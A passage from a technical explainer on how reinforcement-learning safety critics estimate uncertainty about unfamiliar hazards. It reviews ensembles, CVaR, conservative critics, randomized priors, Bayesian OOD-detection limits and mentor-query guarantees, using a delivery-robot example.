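In the first formula, the designer chooses the multiplier $k$. The last formula is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. $Q_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest prediction, and $m$ is the number of predictions that count as the worst. CVaR equals the mean when $m = K$ and the maximum when $m = 1$.

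For example, the delivery robot may have to choose between driving over an unfamiliar patch on the floor and squeezing past some crates. Its five critics predict costs of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 for the patch, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the crates.

| Rule | Patch | Crates | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.46 | patch |
| Mean + 1 standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.51 | patch |
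| CVaR, worst two of five | 0.40 | 0.50 | patch |
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 0.77 | 0.57 | crates |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.50 | crates |

The choice depends on how much weight the rule gives to the one critic that predicts 0.7. With the standard-deviation rule, the robot switches to the crates once $k$ exceeds about 1.14. Adding a critic to the ensemble can raise the maximum but never lower it. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the maximum is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean with four critics and 1.54 with ten.

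All of these rules use only the five predictions, so if a harmless mat and an acid puddle produce the same predictions, the robot treats them the same way. None of the rules can detect the weakened panel if all five critics miss it.

### RACER: the worst outcomes of a pooled ensemble

CVaR can also combine critics that each predict a whole distribution. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used it to train a small off-road car to drive fast with fewer crashes. It pools the distributions over future reward from separately trained critic networks, then trains the policy to maximize the average of the worst part, for instance the worst 10%. The worst part is the low end for critics that predict reward and the high end for critics that predict cost.

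Suppose a rollover costs 1 and everything else costs 0. Four critics predict no chance of a rollover and the fifth predicts a 50% chance. The pooled distribution then has a 10% chance of a rollover, so its mean cost is 0.1. But its worst 10% consists entirely of rollovers, so its CVaR is 1. Calculating CVaR for each critic and then averaging would give 0.2.

Stachowicz and Levine prove that pooling the critics' distributions before taking the CVaR is never less cautious than averaging the critics' separate CVaRs. They also prove that the gap is at most the average distance between each critic's worst-case tail and the pooled tail, so pooling adds no caution when the critics agree about the worst outcomes.

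However, if all five critics had predicted a 10% chance of a rollover, the pooled distribution and its CVaR would have been the same. Pooled CVaR therefore mixes lack of knowledge with chance, as the total variance of an ensemble does. This mixing is fine for RACER because it is meant to avoid both.

RACER also uses a training term that widens the critics' output distributions for actions beyond the car's current limits and narrows them for recorded actions. The designers therefore built in some of the uncertainty about untried actions. A second mechanism is a speed limit that starts low and rises during training as long as a higher limit improves the CVaR. This requires a set of actions known to be fairly safe from the start, such as driving slowly.

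On a real car at one-tenth scale, RACER had two failures during training, compared with four for a standard algorithm, and ended up about 14% faster. These counts are too small to show much. The simulations are more informative. They report the number of rollovers in 250,000 steps, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm | 287 | 363 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 265 |
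| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 165 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 152 |
| RACER | 69 | 100 |

The safety critic was at a disadvantage because it had no earlier data on unsafe actions. The comparison within RACER is fairer, and it suggests that handling epistemic uncertainty reduced rollovers by about 40%. However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of natural disagreement from that of the widening term.

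Stachowicz and Levine also examined the critics just before one simulated rollover. Only one ensemble member predicted it, so the average prediction stayed favourable while the CVaR fell sharply. The disagreement was useful here, but rollovers had happened many times in training, so the experiment tested a known hazard that most of the critics had learned poorly, not an unmodeled one.

### Latent Q-Barrier Shielding: the highest of four critics

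Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum rule to agents whose networks stay fixed after training. Such an agent adapts to a new task by taking the record of its earlier episodes as an input. Each episode has a cost budget. Before each action, the shield subtracts the highest of four cost predictions from the remaining budget $B$:

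$$b(s,a) = B - \max_{i} Q_i(s,a), \qquad \text{weight} = e^{-\max(0,\,-b)}$$

Actions predicted to stay within the budget keep their full weight. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 1 keeps 37% of its weight, and one predicted to exceed it by 3 keeps 5%. The agent then samples an action using these weights, so a risky action becomes unlikely but remains possible. In practice, the shield first multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, which cancels some of the caution that the maximum adds.

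The researchers compared the shielded agent with the same kind of agent without a shield. In a grid world with invisible obstacles, the shield reduced the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the return, the total reward per episode, from 0.62 to 0.90. A simulated four-legged robot also did better on both measures. In two navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs at first, but lower ones from the second or third episode on. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, whose cost fell by 81% but return fell by 39%.

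Kwon and colleagues also checked whether the critics' estimates were high enough. For each step, the estimate should be at least the observed cost plus the discounted estimate for the best available next action. The table gives the share of the shield's steps that passed this check, calculated once with the average of the four critics and once with their maximum. The shield itself used the maximum throughout.

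| Task | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Navigation, point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
| Navigation, car | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 88.6% | 89.9% |

The maximum helped in three tasks and slightly hurt in two. It can hurt, even though it is never lower than the average, because it raises the estimate for the next state as well as the current one. If the next state's estimate rises more, a step that passed the check before can fail. Passing the check also doesn't prove that the predicted cost is correct, because the check uses the critic's own estimate of the future.

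Kwon and colleagues point to the model that predicts the next internal state as the reason for the excessive caution on HalfCheetah, where its error was about five times as large as on the next-worst task. This explanation is plausible but not very convincing, because the shield doesn't use that model to choose actions. The error also changed the predicted cost less on HalfCheetah than on any other task, although the cost scales differ between tasks.

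These diagnostics come from what the researchers call out-of-distribution trajectories. In the grid world and the navigation tasks, goals and obstacles were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edges in testing. The two running tasks used new target speeds within the training range. This tests whether the critics still work when familiar hazards appear in new places, like the delivery robot's crate in a corridor.

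### A filter that pushes less when critics disagree

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains five critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid a terminal failure, such as a fall, over the next several steps. It then averages the two lowest predicted probabilities of staying safe (CVaR over the worst 40%). This ordinary pessimism makes the safety filter act sooner, but uncertainty can also make a filter weaker.

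The filter then changes the proposed action $u_0$ in the direction that most increases predicted safety:

$$u = u_0 + \frac{\max(0,\; c - a^\top u_0)}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\,a$$

Here $a$ is the gradient of predicted safety with respect to the action, $c$ is the level the safety condition requires, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The ensemble's standard deviation $\sigma$ is in the denominator, so more disagreement makes the correction smaller. Ju and colleagues intend this to relax the safety condition in a controlled way when the critics are uncertain. This makes some sense, because a large correction based on an unreliable gradient could itself make the robot fall. But for an unmodeled hazard, the filter intervenes more weakly where disagreement is highest.

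With the paper's setting of $\lambda = 1000$, disagreement usually has little effect on the correction. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, disagreement reduces the correction by about 1% when the gradient has length 0.1 and by about 47% when it has length 0.01. The relaxation therefore matters mainly where predicted safety hardly depends on the action.

The critics were trained on flat ground, and the tests added uneven ground and stronger pushes. The robot succeeded more often with the filter than with no filter or a different learned filter. Ju and colleagues also compared their critics with SafeFall, an existing method for predicting falls. On flat ground, their critics warned of a failure about 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead, compared with 12 steps for SafeFall. They detected 92% of unsafe episodes, compared with SafeFall's 83%, but had a higher false-alarm rate, 7.4% versus 1.6%. On uneven ground, their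 critics detected 82% of unsafe episodes and SafeFall detected 75%.

These rates are hard to reconcile with the overall accuracy of about 60% reported for both methods. A detector that catches 92% of unsafe episodes and clears about 93% of safe ones should have an accuracy above 90%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ensemble, because the two methods label their training data differently.

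In a single recorded run, the critic's uncertainty rose even though the robot was not about to fall. This version of the critic relies on a simulator to predict the next state. At one point, the predicted safety dropped to about 0.5, disagreement jumped, and the filter changed the robot's action, but the critic's value for the state that actually followed was still close to 1. Ju and colleagues attribute the false alarm to a mismatch between the simulator and the test conditions.

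### Raising costs without measuring uncertainty

Conservative critics avoid the problem of estimating uncertainty. The best-known example in safe reinforcement learning is Conservative Safety Critics, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues. As Bethell and colleagues describe the method, it penalizes the critic during training for predicting low costs for the policy's new actions. In a simple form, the training loss is the usual Bellman error plus the term

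$$-\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimizing this term raises the predicted cost of actions that the policy would take and lowers the predicted cost of recorded actions. Where the two coincide, the changes cancel. Where the policy prefers an action that nobody has tried, its cost goes up. A single network is enough, and it doesn't output any measure of confidence.

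Constraints Penalized Q-learning, by Xu and colleagues, uses a similar idea for offline safe reinforcement learning. It trains the cost critic to give high costs to out-of-distribution actions, which marks them as unsafe by construction. Caution is more justified offline, because the agent cannot try an action during training to check its estimate.

The conservative term above applies to untried actions in recorded states, such as a sharp turn in a corridor where the data contain only straight driving. No recorded state contains an acid puddle, so training never directly raises the cost of driving into one. The critic may still output a high cost there, but only if the increases it learned elsewhere generalize to the puddle. RACER's widening term has the same limitation, since it also applies to new actions in recorded states.

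### The over-conservatism objection

The main objection to conservative critics is that they make too many things look dangerous. Many safe reinforcement learning systems train the policy to maximize predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times predicted cost, where $\lambda$ is a weight that rises when the agent exceeds its cost limit. The policy therefore needs to know which actions have lower costs than others. Bethell and colleagues argue that conservative training inflates costs over large regions, which makes dangerous actions harder to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones. When $\lambda$ is high, nearly every action can look unsafe and learning stalls.

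If the delivery robot avoids every mat, it also gets no evidence that mats are harmless, so its cost estimate for them stays high however long it works in the building.

The reply is to concentrate caution where the critic is uncertain. Bethell and colleagues do this in their Uncertain Safety Critic with a score called Gauss-Newton influence. Let $g(s,a)$ be the gradient of the critic's prediction with respect to its weights, a list of how much each weight affects the prediction. For a training batch of $n$ recorded state-action pairs, with gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$, the score is

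$$u(s,a) = g(s,a)^\top\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1} g(s,a)$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that makes the inverse possible. The score is low if many pairs in the batch affect the prediction through the same weights, since they then pin those weights down. It is high if the prediction depends on weights that the rest of the batch barely constrains.

For a critic with one weight $w$, input $x$ and prediction $wx$, the gradient is $x$. If a batch has inputs 1, 1, 1 and 3 and $\delta$ is negligible, the squared gradients sum to $1+1+1+9=12$. The scores are $1/12 \approx 0.08$ for each of the first three inputs and $9/12 = 0.75$ for the last. The calculation doesn't use the costs recorded for these inputs.

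$\delta u$ equals the Gaussian-process variance with noise variance $\delta$ and a kernel that takes the dot product of the two inputs' gradients. The score therefore measures how novel an input is relative to the batch. In a neural network, recorded costs can still affect the score indirectly, because training on them changes the gradients.

The training algorithm multiplies the conservative penalty by $\log(1+u)$, and doubles this weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. If $w$ is positive, the last input in the example gets a weight of about 1.12 and the others about 0.08. So the method does give more weight to harm, but through the doubling rule and the critic's existing cost estimate. The uncertainty score itself doesn't supply that information. (The published loss appears to have a sign error. Minimizing it as printed would lower the predicted cost of alternative actions,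 whereas the accompanying text describes the opposite.)

In a second step, the algorithm picks the most uncertain recorded pairs and trains the critic towards a weighted average of the costs of their nearest confidently predicted neighbours. This helps if cost changes smoothly, as it may around a mat, but it could be harmful around a small, rare hazard. If the data contain one high-cost drive through a puddle and many safe drives close by, the average would pull the puddle's predicted cost down. The critic's uncertainty could also fall without any new observation.

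Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations and 83% less error in the cost gradient. In the conference version, they specify that the 40% is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism, on a task where a car must press a button while avoiding hazards. The average cost per episode fell from 9.50 to 6.02, but the conservative critic did slightly better, with 5.57. The 83% is relative to an ordinary safety critic on another driving task. Compared with the conservative critic, the reduction in gradient error was about 95%, which supports the claim that uniform conservatism distorts the cost map.

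The Uncertain Safety Critic had a lower average cost than the conservative critic on five of the six training tasks, mostly by small margins, and a higher reward on four. It still exceeded the cost limit on four tasks. In ten test runs of each trained agent, it completed both button tasks every time, while the conservative critic completed them in 70% and 80% of runs. On the easier button task, however, the Uncertain Safety Critic's average cost in these runs was 15.9, compared with 7.9 for the conservative critic. These results support the reply to the objection well on task completion, but less clearly on safety.

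The researchers also found that the critic's prediction errors tended to rise with its uncertainty score. This is useful, but the errors can be in either direction. The critic could be just as wrong in predicting that a mat is costly as in predicting that a puddle is harmless.

### When assuming danger pays off

Pessimism means assuming that the unknown is dangerous without detecting whether it is. This can still be sensible. Suppose the robot's penalty is 1 for driving into a hazard and 0.05 for the time lost going round an unfamiliar object. Going round is then better on average if more than 5% of such objects are hazards. That percentage depends on the building, and the critics' disagreement doesn't measure it.

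A fall in accidents doesn't by itself show that a critic's uncertainty can distinguish new hazards from harmless novelties. A robot that avoids everything new will have fewer accidents with new hazards, even if its uncertainty is as high for harmless mats as for acid. Neither the RACER experiments nor the Q-barrier shield experiments compared the critics' uncertainty on harmful and harmless novelties.

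## What theory says about when uncertainty must rise

For a simple enough critic, we can calculate exactly whether uncertainty is higher for harmful novelties than for harmless ones. The calculation also helps explain what happens in neural networks, where exact answers are usually unavailable.

### A critic with three weights

Suppose the delivery robot's camera outputs three features of whatever lies ahead, $x = (x_{\text{crate}}, x_{\text{mat}}, x_{\text{acid}})$. Each feature is 1 if the thing is present and 0 otherwise. The critic predicts only the immediate cost, as a weighted sum $w^\top x$ with no constant term. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and recorded costs contain noise with standard deviation 0.1. The training data are 100 drives into a crate, each with a cost of about 1, with no mats or acid present.

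Bayes' rule has an exact solution for such a critic, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use as their test case. After training, the covariance of the weights and the uncertainty of a prediction are

$$\Sigma = \Big(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \frac{1}{\lambda}I\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \text{sd}(x) = \sqrt{x^\top \Sigma\, x}$$

where the rows of $X$ are the recorded inputs, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\lambda$ is the prior variance. Only crates appear in the data, so the crate weight has a precision (one divided by the variance) of $100/0.01 + 1 = 10{,}001$ and a standard deviation of about 0.01. The data add nothing to the precision of the other two weights, which stays at 1.

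| Input | Features | Predicted cost | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Coloured mat | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Acid puddle | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Weakened panel | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The mat and the acid have equal uncertainty. The panel shows no feature, so any choice of weights gives it a cost of zero, the same as ordinary floor.

As with a Gaussian process whose kernel is fixed, the recorded costs affect only the critic's predictions. Its uncertainties depend on the input, the recorded inputs, the noise level and the prior, so they would be the same if every crate had been harmless. A designer could make the critic more uncertain about acid by giving the acid weight a wider prior than the mat weight, but would need to have thought of acid already.

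If a pessimistic robot adds two standard deviations to each predicted cost, the adjusted cost is 2.00 for both the mat and the acid, 1.02 for the crate and zero for the panel. Given a choice between a mat and a crate, the robot would therefore hit the crate.

Novelty raises this uncertainty only insofar as it involves weights that the data leave open, so distance from the data is not enough to predict it. Suppose a stack of three crates registers as (3, 0, 0). It lies 2 units from the recorded crates, whereas the mat lies only about 1.4 units away. Yet the critic's uncertainty is 0.03 for the stack and 1 for the mat, because the stack depends only on a weight that the data have determined closely. Osband and colleagues make a similar point against agents that measure uncertainty by how rarely they have visited similar states. Covering a space of $d$ dimensions to within a distance $\varepsilon$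 takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^d$ measurements, but an agent can learn $d$ linear weights from roughly $d$ measurements.

The harm hypothesis relies on new hazards partly resembling old ones. To model this resemblance, suppose the camera registers each crate as two features, an edge and brown cardboard, which always occur together in training. The data then determine that the two weights sum to about 1, but not how that sum is split between them. An edge without cardboard has a predicted cost of 0.5 and an uncertainty of about 0.71. If the puddle has such an edge, its total uncertainty is $\sqrt{1 + 0.5} \approx 1.22$, compared with 1 for a flat mat.

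The harm hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the explanation is different. A mat with a raised edge would also get 1.22. So would the puddle if the crates in training had been harmless, but its predicted cost would then have been zero instead of 0.5, because the predicted cost reflects what the critic has learned about harm.

A more general argument applies to any critic, linear or not. Suppose two buildings look identical, but in one acid has cost 1 and mats have cost 0, and in the other these costs are swapped. The robot trained in the same warehouse before entering either one, so it has the same critic and the same uncertainties in both. If the acid has the higher uncertainty, an alarm based on uncertainty ranks the pair correctly in the first building and wrongly in the second. If both buildings are equally likely, the expected AUROC on this pair is 0.5, however the critic estimates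 its uncertainty.

Doing better requires a reason to think one building is more likely than the other. For example, unknown liquids may be more dangerous than unknown fabrics. But the critic can use this difference only if the designer puts it in the prior or the training data contain evidence for it.

### The same critic as an ensemble

Now suppose the designer trains an ensemble of linear critics by gradient descent instead of applying Bayes' rule. Each critic starts with random weights of standard deviation 1. For squared error, an update changes weight $j$ in proportion to

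$$\big(w^\top x - c\big)\,x_j$$

where $c$ is the recorded cost. The mat and acid features are zero in every recorded drive, so their weights receive no gradient and never move. All the critics learn the cost of a crate, but for the mat and the acid they still give the predictions they started with.

The disagreement therefore stays at 1, which matches the exact answer only because the designer happened to choose starting weights with the same spread as the prior. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, the disagreement would be 0.1, and no one could tell from the training data that this was too low.

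Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each update to discourage needlessly complicated solutions, makes matters worse. If each update shrinks the weights by 0.1%, the mat and acid weights have 0.7% of their original size after 5,000 updates. Disagreement about the acid has then fallen from 1 to 0.007, below the exact uncertainty for the crate, so the ensemble has become confident about acid without any data on it.

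Osband and colleagues prove that two changes restore the exact answer for linear critics. The training algorithm adds fresh noise to the costs that each critic learns from, and it shrinks the critic's weights towards a random draw from the prior instead of towards zero. Critic $k$ then minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(c_i + \epsilon_{ik} - w^\top x_i\big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert w - \tilde w_k\rVert^2$$

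where $\epsilon_{ik}$ is the added noise and $\tilde w_k$ is the draw from the prior. The spread across many such critics is 0.01 for the crate and 1 for both the mat and the acid.

Another method, equivalent in the linear case, gives each critic a randomized prior function, which is a random function that training never changes. The critic's prediction is the sum of this function and a trainable part, which is adjusted until the sum fits the data. The trainable parts cancel the differences between the prior functions where there is enough data, but those differences can remain in the predictions elsewhere.

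The two methods are no longer equivalent for neural networks, and Osband and colleagues found that the fixed functions worked much better. They suggest that a network has far too many weights for shrinkage to control its output well. Starting weights also affect how easily a network trains, so an engineer may not be free to choose them as a prior.

Prior functions matter most when every recorded cost is zero. Such data are common, since a company may have years of driving logs without an accident. Every resample that a bootstrapped ensemble draws from these logs also contains only zero costs, so the critics can all fit their data by predicting zero everywhere, including for acid.

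Osband and colleagues demonstrate the problem with small networks and eleven data points. The inputs run from −1 to 1, and the target is zero everywhere except at the last point, where it is 5. The networks in a plain ensemble fit all eleven points and barely disagree anywhere. In a bootstrapped ensemble, the networks disagree widely beyond the right-hand end of the data but hardly at all beyond the left.

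This is probably because some resamples leave out the unusual point. If each critic draws eleven points with replacement, about 35% of the critics never train on the value of 5, and their predictions on that side differ from the others'. So recorded costs can affect a bootstrapped ensemble's disagreement, although they don't affect the linear critic's exact uncertainty. A new hazard could get higher uncertainty because it lies in the same direction as a rare recorded one, which gives the harm hypothesis some support. But a harmless object in that direction would also get higher uncertainty, and a hazard on the other side would get almost none.

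The main experiments with prior functions concern exploration, where an agent seeks out disagreement between critics instead of avoiding it. These experiments still test whether critics disagree where data are missing. In one task, an agent falls through a grid of $N$ rows and can move left or right at each step. Only one of the $2^N$ routes earns a reward, and moving right usually brings a small penalty. Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 critics on grids of up to 60 rows. With prior functions, learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Ensembles without prior functions, or with weight shrinkage instead, did not scale to large grids.

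On another task, swinging up a pole mounted on a cart, only the ensemble with prior functions earned any reward. When the prior functions were too small, the agent learned to stand still, and when they were large, training took longer to override them where data existed. Similarly, prior functions can keep a safety alarm's critics from all predicting zero by default, but the designer still has to choose how much the critics should disagree where there is no data.

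Shared targets can stop uncertainty from spreading back to earlier states, and so can the choice of loss function. Suppose a critic outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$ for the current state, while the cost of the next state has mean $\mu'$ and variance $s'^2$. If the training algorithm treats the two as independent and minimizes their expected squared difference, the loss is

$$(\mu - \mu')^2 + s^2 + s'^2$$

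This loss is lowest at $s^2 = 0$, however large $s'^2$ is. Osband and colleagues point out that much work on variational inference, an approximate form of Bayesian learning, uses it.

### Wrong models, discarded features and unsuitable priors

The three-weight critic could represent the acid hazard because it had a weight for acid. If a critic's model class, the set of functions it can represent, leaves out a hazard, even exact Bayesian inference cannot make the critic uncertain about that hazard.

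For example, the robot may be safe on a ramp without a load and on flat ground with a heavy load, but tip over on a ramp with a heavy load. A linear critic with one weight for "ramp" and one for "load" trains on 100 drives of each safe kind. It then predicts a cost of zero for the combination, with an uncertainty of only 0.014, because it cannot represent costs that arise from two features together. Adding a weight for the combination, with the same prior, raises the uncertainty to about 1. But doing this for every pair of 20 features requires 190 extra weights, and the critic is then also uncertain about every harmless combination it has not encountered.

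Wizgall and colleagues distinguish the posterior that a critic computes from the one that correct assumptions about the world would give. The two can differ by any amount in both centre and spread. The computed spread is reliable only when the critic's assumptions are close enough to the truth, which cannot be determined from the critic alone.

Even correct assumptions do not guarantee high uncertainty far from the data. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose the truth is one of only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Enough data from one small region will rule out the wrong function and leave no uncertainty anywhere. This is rational, but it means that uncertainty does not measure distance from the data. It appears to do so only when many functions fit the data equally well and differ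 elsewhere.

Neural networks can still have this problem, even though they can represent a great many functions, because they also learn which features of an input to use, and training does little to preserve features that don't help with the training task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard detector based on distance between these features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

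Li and colleagues also measured how much of this problem a better detector could fix. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. Unlike any real alarm, this classifier learned from examples of the unfamiliar images, but it still could not separate the two groups cleanly on difficult test sets. The features lacked some of the necessary information, or at least did not contain it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

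Keeping only the most useful feature directions improved the distance-based detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on other sets, so a designer would have to know what kind of novelty to expect before choosing which directions to keep.

These were classifiers, whereas a cost critic discards features that don't help predict cost. This can reduce false alarms. If the training data contain harmless mats in many colours, the critic may learn to ignore colour, and a mat in a new colour will then cause no alarm. But a critic that ignores colour can also miss a hazard that resembles something safe, such as acid that differs from harmless puddles only in colour.

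The prior over functions can also keep uncertainty low away from the data. Gaussian processes with a radial basis function kernel avoid this problem, because the similarity of two inputs depends only on the distance between them. After a single observation with negligible noise, the variance at distance $r$ is

$$1 - e^{-r^2/\ell^2}$$

where $\ell$ is a length that the designer chooses. At half of $\ell$ the variance is 0.22, at $\ell$ it is 0.63, and at twice $\ell$ it is 0.98. The uncertainty starts high everywhere and falls only near the data, so it returns to its starting value in any unexplored direction.

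A neural network with suitably chosen random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. The kernel of that process depends on the network's activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. D'Angelo and Henning studied the kernel for ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. Its prior variance differs from one input to another, and they found no link between the similarity it assigns to two inputs and the distance between them. On a simple dataset with two clusters of points, uncertainty followed the data less well with the ReLU kernel than with the radial basis function kernel. Finite networks behaved much like the infinite ones, even when the researchers used a careful sampling method to rule out poor approximation as the cause.

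Similar failures occurred with images. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the infinitely wide ReLU network had much higher uncertainty for one ordinary test digit than for one picture of clothing. The inputs with the lowest uncertainty did not always look like digits.

Engineers can design networks whose priors behave more like the radial basis function kernel, for instance by using cosine activations, but this may make predictions less accurate. D'Angelo and Henning compared two priors on data from a repeating pattern. The prior that encoded the repetition had about half the test error of the one that did not. It also had low uncertainty far from the data, because it extended the pattern there. A critic that correctly assumes floor tiles behave the same way in every building will also have low uncertainty in a new building. This prevents many unnecessary stops, but the critic's uncertainty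 will give no warning if the assumption fails.

Testing a critic on a few kinds of unfamiliar input cannot cover every failure of this kind. D'Angelo and Henning suggest sampling inputs for which the model has low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. For the delivery robot, an engineer could search for images for which the critic has low uncertainty and check whether any show something new. This could reveal discarded features or an unsuitable prior before they lead to an accident. It would not reveal the weakened panel, because the panel's image does resemble the training data.

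### A pessimistic agent that respects precedent

Some theorems guarantee caution about unmodeled hazards under strong assumptions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an idealized agent that considers many possible models of the world. Each model predicts observations and rewards from the whole history, so the guarantee does not require the world to have a simple state. The agent assigns each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

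At each step, the agent ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model in this set. It hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator, if the mentor would do sufficiently better according to a randomly sampled pair of a world-model and a model of the mentor, or if every available policy has a worst-case value of zero.

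Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as driving into acid. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, though the mentor might. The probability is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior probability of one particular model. This model, $\mu_E$, matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

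The proof depends on this pessimistic twin of the true model. Until $E$ happens, both models make identical predictions, so observations cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays in the set the agent considers, and any policy that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses another policy or hands over to the mentor.

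The twin's probability could still fall too far if the true model's probability fell through bad luck. Under Bayes' rule, the chance that the true model's probability ever drops to $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. Because the ratio between the two probabilities is fixed, the same limit applies to the twin, which gives the bound.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If the twin has a prior probability of 0.001, then $\beta = 0.99999$ guarantees at least a 99% chance that the agent never causes the event. With $\beta = 0.99$, the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter note that if a mentor chose the actions for a period before the agent took over, the true model's probability could rise, and the twin's with it, but the agent would still need to include some unlikely models.

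The proof doesn't depend on whether $E$ is harmful. A twin also exists for the first drive over a mat, and no evidence counts against that twin until someone drives over one. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would avoid both the mat and the acid. At a fixed level of pessimism, which events the theorem covers depends on their twins' prior probabilities, which may reflect how simple an event is to describe more than how dangerous it is. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge this, writing that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty".

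The robot eventually learns which new things are acceptable from what the mentor does, not from its own uncertainty. If the mentor drives over the mat and the robot still receives some reward, this rules out the mat's twin, and the robot no longer needs to avoid mats because of it. A sensible mentor never drives into the acid, so the acid's twin remains possible.

This also explains how such a cautious agent can be useful. In the long run, its policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. It can even outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between two actions, although one gives twice the reward of the other. The agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time. Its pessimism doesn't prevent this because both actions have precedents.

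The guarantee requires the true world to be among the agent's models. Including every model that a computer could run would satisfy this, but it makes the calculations intractable. The models must also include the twin, so a program must be able to detect $E$ from the history of actions and observations. Finally, the event must be new. If the weakened panel looks exactly like panels the robot has already crossed, then crossing a panel that looks like that is not new, and the theorem gives no protection.

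### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

A different approach replaces Bayesian inference with a measure of similarity. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that receives an input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs over all $T$ steps is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows.

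Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any algorithm whose rate of asking for help goes to zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action in each section independently, so the algorithm can't use advice about one section to learn about the others. Each wrong action is only slightly risky, but the algorithm takes so many of them that catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

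For example, suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In the proof's construction, with the slope parameter set to 1, a wrong action has on average a 0.0025% chance of causing catastrophe. The agent asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. It therefore makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly one in 77,000.

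Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, local generalization, limits how much can go wrong when the agent copies advice from a similar input. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$ and $\mu_t$ gives the payoff at step $t$, then for any two inputs

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. The other assumption is that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One such condition is that the class has a finite VC dimension. For two actions, this is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions. The inputs must then also be spread out enough that no tiny region attracts most of them.

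The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it queries the mentor with a small probability and otherwise samples a policy according to these weights. Before acting on the sampled policy, it finds the nearest input on which the mentor recommended the same action. If the distance to that input is greater than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of input dimensions, it queries the mentor.

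This check limits the cost of each mistake. Whenever the agent acts alone, the mentor has recommended the same action for an input no more than $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ away, so the loss compared with the mentor is at most $L\varepsilon^{1/n}$. Learning from the mentor's answers keeps the number of mistakes to about $T\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Multiplying the two and choosing $\varepsilon$ suitably gives

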